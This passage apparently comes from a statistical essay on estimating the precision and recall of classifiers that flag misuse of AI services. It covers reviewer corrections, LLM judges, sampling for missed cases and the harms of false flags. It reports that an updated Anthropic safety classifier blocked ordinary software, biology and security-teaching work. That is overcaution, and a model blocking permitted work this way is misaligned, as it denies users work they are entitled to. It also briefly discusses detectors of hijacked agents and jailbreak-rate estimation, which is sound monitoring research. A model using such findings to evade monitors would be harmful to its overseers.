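The base-rate formula predicted the precision of each set to within 3.3%, partly because Huang and colleagues used the recall they had measured in that set. Nobody would know that recall in advance. With the 90% recall from the Federal Reserve meetings, the formula would have predicted about 23% precision for the inflation dates instead of 18%, but 23% is still a much better forecast than 95%.

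Medical tests also tend to catch a larger share of real cases in settings where the disease is common, partly because the patients there are sicker. Recall measured on trafficking cases found by police may be too high for the same reason, if police mostly find the blatant ones.

The false-positive rate can also change, because it depends on which innocent items the classifier is run on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on classifiers for detecting AI agents under an attacker's control. At a threshold that caught 80% of attacks, one classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 12% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 4% if all of them were hard. On the study's mix of harmless runs, it was 7.6%.

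A misuse classifier could therefore do reasonably well on a general chatbot and badly on a coding product that many security testers use, even if misuse were equally common on both.

### Reviewing a random sample of live flags

A company can avoid most of these assumptions by reviewing a random sample of its live flags, which reflect the real base rate and the real mix of innocent users. If reviewers judge the sample correctly, the share they confirm is an estimate of precision, and the company doesn't need to know the recall, the false-positive rate or the base rate.

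Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang (2026) provide a worked example from economics in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*. They used keywords to search nearly two million newspaper articles for ones about uncertainty over economic policy, and flagged 23,357. For each of six newspapers, a program chose 20 months at random and four flagged articles from each month, or 480 in total. It also mixed in 120 articles that had narrowly missed being flagged, so that the reviewers could not tell which articles the keywords had flagged. Two people independently read 120 of the 600 articles and agreed on 87.5% of them, and a third person settled the disagreements.

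The reviewers confirmed 337 of the 480 flags, a precision of 70.2%. About 30% of the flags were wrong, which would be roughly 7,000 articles in the full collection. If nearly all the unflagged articles were about something else, the false-positive rate was only about 0.4%. Landowska and colleagues also report an "FP rate" of 25.4%, which is the number of false flags divided by the number of articles that mention both the economy and uncertainty. All three error rates are correct but have different denominators, so readers need to check which one was used.

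To copy this method, a company needs a list of every flag the live classifier raised in a stated period, including flags that an automated system later dismissed. It should use a random number generator to draw the sample from that list rather than from the reviewers' queue, which may not contain every flag.

### Putting an interval around the estimate

Suppose reviewers confirm 60 of 200 random flags, or 30%. Another 200 flags would give a slightly different answer, so the company should report an interval. Landowska and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and low percentages. If *x* is the confirmed share, *n* is the number of flags and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are:

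(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers confirmed 60 of 200 flags, the Wilson interval for precision is 24% to 37%. If they confirmed none of 50, the Wilson interval is 0% to 7%, whereas the usual textbook formula gives 0% to 0%.

At low precision, an interval that looks narrow can still cover very different review workloads. If reviewers confirm two out of 200 flags, the interval for precision runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. They would have to read about 360 flagged conversations to find a real case at the low end, and about 28 at the high end.

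The Wilson interval also assumes that each flag is a separate piece of evidence, which is false if many flags come from the same account or campaign. Suppose the 200 flags came from 40 campaigns, with five flags each. If one flag in a campaign is fraud, the other four probably are too. A common adjustment is to divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of flags per campaign and *ρ* is the correlation between flags in the same campaign:

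| Correlation within campaigns | Effective number of flags | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 200 | 24% to 37% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 20% to 42% |
| 1 (always the same status) | 40 | 18% to 45% |

A cluster bootstrap is easier when campaigns differ in size. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used one because comparisons between reviews of the same paper were related. The researchers drew 82 papers at random from the 82 in the study, with repeats allowed, kept all the comparisons from each paper together, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the results. A company could do the same with campaigns instead of papers.

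The company must also decide whether to count flags or accounts. If one fraudster triggers 500 flags and 500 innocent users trigger one each, precision is 50% by flag but only 0.2% by account. A company that bans accounts based on flags should sample accounts.

Some categories may deserve a larger sample than others. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 flags are for planned violence, and the company reviews 100 of those and 100 of the rest. If reviewers confirm 70 of the violence flags and 20 of the others, it would be wrong to report 90 out of 200, or 45%. Each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

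0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%

Weighting makes the overall estimate less certain. In this example, the 200 flags give an estimate about as precise as 122 flags drawn with equal probability would. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sample that Pinterest has drawn every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. Pinterest uses classifier scores to sample risky content more often, corrects for this with the weights, and never uses the scores as labels.

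### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

All of this assumes that the reviewers are right. Let *p* be the true precision. Reviewers confirm a share of the real cases equal to their sensitivity, and they wrongly confirm a share of the innocent ones equal to 1 − specificity:

confirmed share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving this for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

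*p* = (confirmed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers confirm 30% of flags, and their sensitivity is 90% and their specificity 85%. The corrected precision is (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. A sample of 200 flags would then contain 40 real cases, of which reviewers would confirm 36, and 160 innocent ones, of which they would confirm 24. That means 24 of their 60 confirmations, or 40%, would be mistakes.

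The answer changes a great deal with the specificity. This table shows the corrected precision when reviewers confirm 30% of flags:

| Reviewer specificity | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38% | 29% | 26% |
| 90% | 33% | 25% | 22% |
| 85% | 27% | 20% | 18% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a specificity of 70%, the reviewers would confirm 30% of the flags even if every flagged user were innocent. The reviews would then provide no evidence that the classifier has ever caught anyone, though they wouldn't prove that it hasn't. Below 70%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assumed specificity is too low or the share of confirmed flags in the sample was low by chance.

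Specificity is also the harder of the two to estimate when most flags are wrong. It has to be measured on innocent items that the classifier flagged. The classifier flagged those items because they resemble misuse, so a reviewer who clears 99% of ordinary conversations may clear far fewer of them. Similarly, Dobi and colleagues report that false positives from the language model that labels Pinterest's content are rarely harmless and are typically close to violating policy.

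To measure this specificity, the company needs flagged items that outside evidence has shown to be innocent, and it will have few. Suppose it has 40, and its reviewers clear 34. The estimated specificity is 85%, but the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 93%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives a precision of 2% at the low end of that interval and 28% at the high end. With 400 such items and the same estimated specificity, precision would range from 16% to 23%.

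Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that combines the uncertainty from the sample with the uncertainty about the reviewers. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, it rests on this variance:

variance of *p* = [*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *x* is the confirmed share of *n* flags, *s* is the reviewers' sensitivity, measured on *m*₁ known real items, and *c* is their specificity, measured on *m*₀ known innocent items. With 200 flags and 40 known items of each kind, the corrected precision of 20% has an interval of roughly 5% to 35%. Almost two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. Reviewing a million more flags would narrow the interval only to about 8% to 32%, so the company should instead look for more flagged people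 whose innocence it can establish.

A company that has no such people can't calculate this interval. It should instead present precision for a range of specificities, as in the table above, and explain why it considers some more plausible than others.

### Using language models as reviewers

A language model can review far more flags than people can, and researchers have recently applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to language-model judges. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Intervals based on its raw verdicts almost never contained the true value, while their corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

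The correction still works when the share of real cases differs between the live flags and the labelled examples used to measure the judge. This is useful for misuse, where known cases often come from an unusual source. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same on both sets, and blatant cases from police files could easily make a judge look more sensitive than it is on live flags.

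Lee and colleagues also asked whether a judge is worth using if a company has to pay people to label examples for it. They compared seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For all seven, estimating the result directly from the human labels would have been more precise than using those labels to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, using a judge was more precise. A company that can afford 300 careful reviews may therefore get a better estimate from reviewing 300 random flags than from using those reviews to correct a model that has judged a million.

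The correction can also make an estimate worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49.

The cause is the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses. It was 0.38 when Mistral graded Qwen but only 0.09 when Mistral graded Gemma, and the correction used the same error rates for both. A small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator. A company could make the same mistake by measuring a judge's error rates on an old classifier's flags and then using those rates to compare the old classifier with a new one. If the new classifier makes subtler mistakes,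 the judge will probably miss more of them. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately for each system and weakening the claim when the checks look bad.

Having too few labelled examples causes a similar problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a test in which the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Replacing a negative estimate with zero is common, and the study of paper reviews did so, but a company shouldn't present that zero as a finding.

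No correction helps if the automated check never reports a problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them. The language model behind the check often described such problems in its notes, but the developers had made the pass/fail result depend only on crashes and a few fixed rules. When a model reviews misuse flags, its verdict should be able to change the recorded result.

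Even careful human reviewers miss things, so it would be unwise to assume that their sensitivity is 100%. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read the same 80 conversations without seeing the automated results. The annotators disagreed on eight, and in seven of these one had found a real defect that the other had missed.

These human mistakes carry over to any judge that a company measures against human labels. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a second correction is possible if the humans' error rates are known and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The latter condition is doubtful for misuse, because a convincing cover story may fool both the humans and the judge.

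Several of these papers suggest ways to make the estimates more stable:

- Dobi and colleagues measure the model's errors on a random part of the same sample that it labels. They apply the correction once its false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the violation rate it reports.
- *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets limits on how bad the judge's error rates can be. This helps most when labels are scarce, at the cost of a small bias.
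- Prediction-powered inference starts with human reviews of a random subset of flags and uses the model's verdicts on the rest to reduce the random error. Fiedler found that a version of it performed best overall, although most of its intervals for the biology comparison still missed the true difference.

Prediction-powered inference seems the best of these for a company that can properly review some of its live flags, because it gives little weight to a poor judge. But it treats the human reviews as correct, so it estimates precision against the reviewers' judgments.

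### Bounding the unresolved cases

Reviewers who may answer "cannot tell" will leave some flags unresolved, and the company has to decide how to count them.

Suppose investigators examine 200 random flags. They confirm 30, clear 90 and can't settle 80. Precision is lowest if all 80 unresolved users are innocent and highest if all 80 are offenders:

- lowest: 30/200 = 15%
- highest: (30 + 80)/200 = 55%

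Dropping the unresolved flags gives a precision of 30 out of 120, or 25%. This estimate is right only if the unresolved flags contain the same share of real cases as the settled ones, and there is seldom good reason to believe that. If many of the unresolved users were offenders hiding their identity, for example, the true precision would be higher.

In the police files on escort ads, trafficking makes up 90% of the settled non-massage ads. With the 191 unknown ads included, the share could be anywhere from 76% to 91%, so dropping them gives a figure near the top of the possible range.

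The bounds of 15% and 55% also leave out sampling error. A simple way to include it is to take the lower end of the Wilson interval for 30 out of 200 and the upper end for 110 out of 200, which gives a range of 11% to 62%. This range is wide, and a larger sample would barely narrow it, because with 2,000 flags and the same proportions, the bounds themselves would still be 15% and 55%.

The company could improve its estimate by picking 20 of the 80 unresolved flags at random and spending much more time on each. Suppose it settles all 20 and finds that 12 are real. It would then estimate that 48 of the 80 are real, which puts the precision at 78 out of 200, or 39%, compared with the 25% it would have reported by dropping the unresolved flags. Twenty cases are a small sample, so this estimate needs its own confidence interval. If the company still can't settle some of the 20, it should also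 put bounds on the estimate to account for them.

The bounds assume that the 30 confirmations and 90 clearances are correct. A strict standard of proof makes this more likely but leaves more cases unresolved, so it helps to calculate the bounds under a looser standard too. If the looser standard raises the lowest possible precision from 15% to 30%, the increase comes from cases with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and a second team should check a sample of those cases first.

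## Estimating how much misuse is missed

Even a perfect estimate of precision leaves recall unknown, because the missed cases are among the items the classifier did not flag. If 90 of 300 flags are real cases, precision is 30% whether the classifier missed 10 other cases or 10,000. Recall is 90% with 10 misses and under 1% with 10,000.

An audit from November 2026 shows how a precision check can hide missed cases. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a language model read 35,618 LinkedIn job postings and label the ones for fully remote jobs. It flagged 2,450, and about 95% of those flags were correct according to the text of the postings, so anyone who checked only the flags would have approved the labels. But employers had marked 4,787 postings as remote in a separate field, and the model had missed 2,637 of them, or 55%.

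The misses also differed from the hits. The model usually caught remote jobs when a short posting said at the top that they were remote, and tended to miss them when a long posting mentioned it only once. Longer postings were for better-paid jobs, so the labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Removing the misses eliminated this bias, but removing the false positives did not. A misuse classifier could similarly overlook fraud that comes up only once in a long conversation, and a company that studied only flagged conversations would then misjudge what fraud on its service looks like.

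The model's errors explain only part of the 55%, because only about 27% of the missed postings described the job as remote in their text, and 51% didn't mention the working arrangement at all. Recall therefore depends on the target, just as precision does. If the target is intent or harm, the misses include offenders whose conversations look innocent to any reader.

### Why random sampling fails

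One way to estimate how much misuse is missed is to read a random sample of unflagged items. If a share *p* of unflagged items are misuse, the probability of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse. The rate of misuse among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 misses in 10 million conversations. If the classifier had found 90 real cases, its recall could be anywhere from 0.9% to 100%. To show that recall was at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 333,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse, and nearly all of those conversations would be private ones between innocent people and the system.

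Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, explain why recall is so much harder to estimate than accuracy. Every item a reviewer reads helps to estimate accuracy, but only real cases help to estimate recall. The number of random items needed is

recall × (1 − recall) / (standard error² × base rate)

To estimate a recall of 50% with a standard error of five percentage points, the sample has to contain about 100 real cases of misuse. At a base rate of one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 10 million items to find that many.

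Accuracy is easier to estimate but nearly useless for measuring how much misuse a classifier misses. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

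When misuse is rare, reviewers' mistakes can also greatly inflate the estimate of how much is missed. If reviewers wrongly judge one innocent conversation in 1,000 to be misuse, the estimate will be about 10,000 misses in 10 million conversations even if there are none. A language model could review far more conversations than people can, but its count of misses would be meaningless unless its error rate were extremely low. Each apparent miss therefore needs a second, more careful check.

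### Sampling by score band

A company can make better use of its reviewers by concentrating on the items most likely to be misses. It sorts the unflagged items into bands by a classifier's score, reads a random sample from each band, and scales the results up to the size of the band:

estimated misses = sum over all bands of (items in band × real cases found / items read)

In this invented example, reviewers again read 3,000 of 10 million unflagged conversations:

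| Score band | Conversations | Read | Real cases found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 400 | 20 | 100 |
| Middle | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 |
| Lowest | 9,948,000 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 3,000 | 22 | 200 |

If the flags contain 90 real cases, the estimated recall is 90 out of 290, or 31%. A purely random sample of 3,000 would probably have contained no real cases.

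The estimate is weakest in the lowest score band, which by the rule of three could still contain about 18,700 misses. That many would put recall at around 0.5%. The 31% recall estimate is credible only if we have some other reason to believe that offenders almost never score that low.

Wei and colleagues point out that a poor score makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people still decide which items are real cases. But an unbiased estimate is only right on average over many samples, and a company usually has just one. If the lowest band held 1,000 misses, about 85% of samples would include none of them and give an estimated total of roughly 200. Most of the others would include one, which would add 6,200 to the estimate. An estimate that jumps like this when reviewers find one more case is a clear sign that the bands aren't working.

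The method works well when real cases rarely get low scores. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier for finding paragraphs about wages in notes from a central bank's meetings with firms. Reading 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands gave a recall estimate with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. But most of the paragraphs about wages scored above 0.9, and nobody had written them to avoid detection. When Wei and colleagues looked for personal attacks on six Reddit forums, the method reduced the reading needed by only 15% to 42%.

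It helps to define the bands with a different model from the one under test, as Wei and colleagues did when they evaluated their keyword filter. If the classifier's own score defines the bands, everything it completely fails to recognise will fall in the lowest band.

The company also has to divide the reading between bands. The most efficient division is in proportion to

items in band × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

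where *p* is the share of real cases in the band, estimated from a small pilot sample. A pilot that finds no cases in a band would give that band no further reading, although it may hold most of the misses. Farahat avoids this by using the rule-of-three limit instead of zero. In the LinkedIn audit, 28,500 postings had neither a flag nor a keyword suggesting remote work. The limit for this group was 3.3% after the first round of reading, and it fell to 0.9% once Farahat and a language model had read 336 of the postings and found none that described a remote job. That still leaves room for about 250 such postings.

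Marchant and Rubinstein update the sampling plan after every batch, so that reviewers read more of the items that earlier answers suggest will be informative. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often jailbreaks succeed by using a series of rising score thresholds. It multiplies the share of items that pass the first threshold by the share of those that pass the second, and so on. For an event with a probability of one in 100,000, this takes about 100,000 samples instead of 10 million. The result is the rate of high scores. *SCARCE* converts it to a rate of jailbreaks by multiplying by precision and dividing by recall, both measured on labelled examples, so a company that doesn't know its recall can't make this conversion.

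A quicker method is to skip the random reading and use cases investigators have already settled. If 5% of the settled cases with a certain score were fraud, the company assumes that 5% of all conversations with that score are. *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011) describes banks doing this to guess how rejected loan applicants would have repaid. The method assumes that settled and unsettled cases with the same score have the same fraud rate. But investigators usually pick up a low-scoring conversation because of a tip, so the fraud rate among those they settle is probably much higher than among the rest.

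### Reading only the near misses

Some validators read only the items that the classifier almost flagged, but a recall estimate from such a sample could be misleading. The Polish study of newspaper articles about economic policy uncertainty is a good example. Its keyword search flagged an article if it contained words for the economy, for policy and for uncertainty. The 120 near misses in the sample contained words for the economy and uncertainty but none of the policy words, and reviewers judged 34 of them relevant.

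Scaling up gives about 1,150 relevant articles among the 4,054 near misses, compared with about 16,400 among the flagged articles, which would mean a recall of 93%. Landowska and colleagues declined to report recall because 120 articles were too few for a usable confidence interval.

An even better reason not to report it is that the other 1.96 million articles in the collection had no chance of entering the sample. If just 1% of them were relevant, the search would have missed nearly 20,000 more articles and its recall would be about 44%. A larger sample of near misses would not solve this problem.

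An AI company would make the same mistake if it estimated recall by reading only conversations that scored just below its threshold. That sample is still useful for checking whether lowering the threshold slightly would catch more misuse.

### Planting test cases

A company can also have testers imitate misuse on the live service and count how many of their accounts the classifier flags. If it flags 180 of 200 planted scams, its recall on those scams is 90%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 93%. The company knows the true status of every planted case without having to read real users' conversations.

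But planting test scams measures recall only on misuse that someone thought to imitate. Suppose half of all real fraud resembles the planted scams, and the classifier catches 90% of it. The other half uses a method unknown to the testers, and the classifier catches 10% of that. Its recall on all fraud is then 50%, and planting thousands more of the same scams would make the 90% estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 50%. Testers who open new accounts would also fail to imitate the hacker whom Anthropic caught using stolen API keys, because the hacker's traffic was mixed with a legitimate customer's.

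Using planted cases to estimate how much misuse is missed assumes that they are as hard to detect as real ones. If the classifier flags 90% of the planted cases but only 30% of the cases that victims report, the planted cases are too easy. Nearly all of them scoring far above the threshold also suggests this. Planted cases are still useful for noticing faults, because a sudden fall in the share flagged after an update probably means that something broke.

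### Counting what outsiders find

Tips from victims, reports from other companies and police cases reveal misuse without relying on the classifier. For each confirmed case, the company can check whether the classifier had already flagged the account. If outsiders report 40 confirmed cases and the classifier had flagged 12, its estimated recall is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 45%.

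The check has to use the log from before the tip arrived. Running today's classifier on old conversations could overstate its recall, because the company may have trained it on these cases. The company must also decide whether to count accounts or people. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the classifier detected the shooter's first account, but OpenAI discovered the second only after the shooting. That is one success if the company counts people, but one success and apparently one miss if it counts accounts.

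This estimate assumes that the classifier is as likely to flag the cases outsiders find as any other misuse. Blatant offenders are easier for both victims and classifiers to notice, which can make recall look too high. But if the classifier flags a fraudster early and the company closes the account, there may never be a victim to send a tip. Outside reports will then overrepresent the cases the classifier missed, which makes recall look too low. If recall is 60% on police cases and 15% on tips from banks, at least one of these sources is unrepresentative, and averaging the two figures won't correct for that.

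Outside reports can support a weaker claim without this assumption. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, derive an upper limit on the recall of content moderation:

recall ≤ *T* / (*T* + (1 − *δ*)*C*)

Here *T* is the number of violations the system correctly removed, *C* is the number of apparent violations it left up until somebody reported them, and *δ* is the share of those reports that were not genuine misses. In the example, the classifier found 90 real cases and outsiders reported 28 apparent misses. If all 28 were genuine, recall is at most 90 out of 118, or 76%. If a tenth of them were not, the limit rises to 78%.

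The upper limit on recall holds even if few victims report what happened and those who do are unusual, because every unreported miss would only lower recall further. The limit can therefore disprove a claim of 95% recall but never confirm one. A company that received no tips would get a limit of 100%, which is why Agarwal and colleagues insist that finding no contradiction does not show that a recall claim is true.

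The limit will still be too low if *T* is too small. If a different team or an automatic rule also catches fraud, the company has to add those cases to *T*. An estimate of *T* from a sample can also be too small by chance, so Agarwal and colleagues use the upper end of its confidence interval.

### Overlap between two detectors

With two lists of real cases, a company can also estimate how many cases neither list contains. The classifier has found 90, tips have found 40, and 12 are on both lists. If the two detect cases independently, the classifier should catch the same share of all cases as it does of the tipped ones, which is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The 90 cases it found are then 30% of the total:

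total cases = 90 × 40 / 12 = 300

The lists contain 118 different cases, so about 182 are on neither. With only 12 shared cases, the total could be from about 200 to 500 even if the lists are independent.

*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces this formula to attempts to count fish in closed reservoirs. Researchers have since used more elaborate versions to estimate the number of victims of modern slavery, including trafficking. In 2013, five lists from UK police, charities and other bodies contained 2,744 potential victims, only 221 of whom were on more than one list. The Home Office used the pattern of overlap to estimate that there were 10,000 to 13,000 in total.

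The estimate is too low if both detectors find the same easy cases. Suppose there are really 650 cases:

| | Cases | Found by classifier | Found by tips | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 60 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Subtle | 550 | 30 | 22 | 1.2 |
| Total | 650 | 90 | 40 | 12 |

The detectors are independent within each group, and the company sees the same counts of 90, 40 and 12 as before. It would again estimate 300 cases and 30% recall, but the real recall is 14%.

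Binette and Steorts prove that an estimate from two lists is always biased downward when some cases are easier to find than others and the same cases are easy for both lists. In one of their examples, the estimate is only five-ninths of the true total, which would make recall look 1.8 times as high as it is. A third list reduces the bias, but in their model further lists hardly help.

Referrals between the detectors have a similar effect. If the company tells a bank about a suspicious account and the bank then reports it, the overlap is not independent evidence. Early bans have the opposite effect because they keep cases off the second list. The lists alone cannot be used to rule out these effects, because the independence assumption concerns the cases on neither list.

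Agarwal and colleagues consider the overlap between audits and appeals useless for counting wrongful removals, because an obvious mistake is more likely both to fail an audit and to prompt an appeal. Overlap between two detectors still seems to have some use for estimating missed misuse if the detectors work very differently. For example, a text classifier is better paired with a bank's payment records than with a second text classifier.

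A company with three or more lists can partially test its overall estimate. Binette and Steorts treated everyone on one list as a population of known size and used the other lists to estimate that size. In ten such tests, excluding one in which the other lists had no overlap, the typical estimate was between 14% and 39% too low, depending on the method. A large error is a reason to distrust the overall estimate, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, because people on no list may be much harder to find.

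The formula also assumes that both lists contain only real cases. False positives distort it in different ways depending on where they are:

| | Classifier | Tips | Both | Estimated cases | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases only | 90 | 40 | 12 | 300 | 30% |
| 210 false flags, none tipped | 300 | 40 | 12 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 20 false tips, none flagged | 90 | 60 | 12 | 450 | 20% |
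| 8 innocent accounts on both lists | 98 | 48 | 20 | 235 | 42% |

False flags inflate the estimated number of cases but don't change the recall estimate. Innocent accounts on both lists are a more serious problem because they raise the recall estimate. They are also quite likely, since both a classifier and a bank can flag a security tester. Failing to notice that two records describe the same person lowers the recall estimate. If the company recognised only eight of the 12 matches, it would estimate 450 cases and 20% recall.

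### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Researchers often have a few known positives and many unlabelled items, which include both misuse and innocent cases. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for training and testing classifiers on such data without treating every unlabelled item as innocent.

The simplest methods assume that every real case of misuse has the same chance of becoming known. The known cases are then a random sample of all real cases, so the share of them that the classifier flags is an estimate of its recall. Dividing the number of real cases among the flags by this recall gives an estimate of the total number of real cases.

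That assumption fails for trafficking cases that police chose to investigate, because of verification bias. In the invented example of 10,000 escort ads, police investigated youthful ads more often, so a classifier that flagged all the youthful ads seemed to catch 77% of the trafficking ads. It actually caught 400 of the 1,000. Dividing 400 by 0.77 gives an estimated total of about 520 trafficking ads, so a researcher would conclude that the classifier had missed about 120, when it had missed 600.

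The researcher would also misjudge what those missed ads look like. Only 27% of the 740 undiscovered trafficking ads use youthful language, compared with 77% of the known ones, so a classifier trained on the known cases would learn to flag the kinds of ads police had already searched.

More advanced methods give extra weight to kinds of cases that rarely become known. If police discover one subtle case in 50, each known subtle case counts as 50. This requires the chance of discovery, which nobody knows for trafficking, and it can't account for kinds of cases that police never discover. The estimates are also unstable. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) reports that in tests on artificial data, weighted recall estimates became unusable when the chances of discovery were too low, even though the correct chances were known.

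A company can check the assumption that its known positives are a random sample of all fraudsters by comparing the share its classifier flags from each source. If the classifier flags 80% of the fraudsters whom the company's investigators found but only 20% of those whom banks reported, the assumption is false. The 80% is probably the less accurate estimate of recall, because the investigators likely started from the classifier's flags.

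## Weighing the harm of false positives and setting the threshold

A company that knows how often its classifier is wrong still has to decide what to do with each flag. A precision of 30% may be fine if a flag only prompts a second look, but indefensible if it leads to an arrest. The decision depends on how much harm a wrong flag does compared with a missed case. This comparison is harder because wrong flags and missed cases usually harm different people.

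### Sex workers and police attention

For *Policing sex work online*, Brown (2024) interviewed 21 sex workers, academics and members of sex workers' organisations about AI tools that would flag escort ads for the police. Seventeen expected police use of these tools to harm the sex industry. Three said they might support it, depending on the officer, and one fully supported it.

Some interviewees described harm that had already happened. One woman said police entered workplaces with guns drawn and made the workers lie on the floor, often without letting them dress. Another woman lost custody of her child after a court heard that she was a sex worker. A third interviewee said the closure of Backpage had pushed people who couldn't afford other sites into working on the street.

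Buonaguidi adds that the FOSTA-SESTA laws led some general websites to remove sex workers and others to shut down. The remaining sites began to demand more identity documents, which created another risk. When US police raided the headquarters of the escort site eros.com in 2017, they seized copies of identity documents from sex workers worldwide, including undocumented migrants.

No one has shown that a classifier caused any of these events. They are good evidence of what police attention can do to a sex worker, but they don't show how often a wrong flag would lead to it. An officer who receives a flagged ad might send an armed team, make a phone call or do nothing.

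Most of the harms people expect from the tools themselves are still feared rather than observed. A false flag could lead to an arrest where sex work is illegal, or to deportation if the woman in the ad has no right to work in the country. Nine of Brown's interviewees thought sex workers would change how they work to avoid detection. One feared that clients would stop using advertising sites and that she would have to go back to meeting them in places where people drink. Seven worried about workers who rely on drivers, managers or receptionists, because many indicators treat a third party as a sign of trafficking. One of them called escort agencies among the safest ways to work, since experienced women there look after newcomers. If agencies attract flags, honest managers may leave first.

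The closest thing to a direct test in the interviews was a pilot project that used AI to contact sex workers with information about support services. An interviewee who helped run it said that it found one trafficking victim and that the intrusion upset most of the people she contacted. Whether the project was worthwhile depends on how many people it contacted and what happened to the victim afterwards.

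Even a correct flag can do harm if the police handle it badly. One of Brown's interviewees, who had reported her own trafficker, said she would not go to the police again. She said that officers questioned her without a support person and did not tell her about any of the services available to victims. When the trafficker died before the trial, an officer congratulated her.

### Lost accounts and blocked work

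The best-known false positive at a technology company predates current chatbots. In 2022 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos as child sexual abuse material. Google reported the father and closed his account, so he lost his email, family photos and phone number. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred, but the detective had trouble reaching him because his phone number and email no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account.

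A trained reviewer can usually recognise abuse material by looking at it, but nothing in these photos showed that a nurse had requested them. The case is a documented example of harm from a wrong flag, but we can't infer from it how common such mistakes are.

AI companies now send many reports of this kind. OpenAI says that NCMEC reviews them and passes them to the police. If one in 1,000 of the 126,597 reports OpenAI sent in the first half of 2026 were wrong, that would be about 127 wrong reports. These would probably affect fewer than 127 people, because OpenAI can send several reports about the same user.

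Blocked work is a much milder harm, but it probably happens far more often. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarises users' complaints that a classifier Anthropic updated for that model had blocked ordinary software development, work in structural biology, and teaching material on cybersecurity. Users filed more than 30 such complaints in April 2026 on the GitHub page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

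Thirty complaints can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate, because most blocked users don't file a report and those who do are judging their own requests. The most persuasive complaint is that the classifier blocked security work that Anthropic had already exempted. If that is accurate, those blocks were errors by Anthropic's own standard, and we can tell without guessing what the users intended.

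### What a missed case costs

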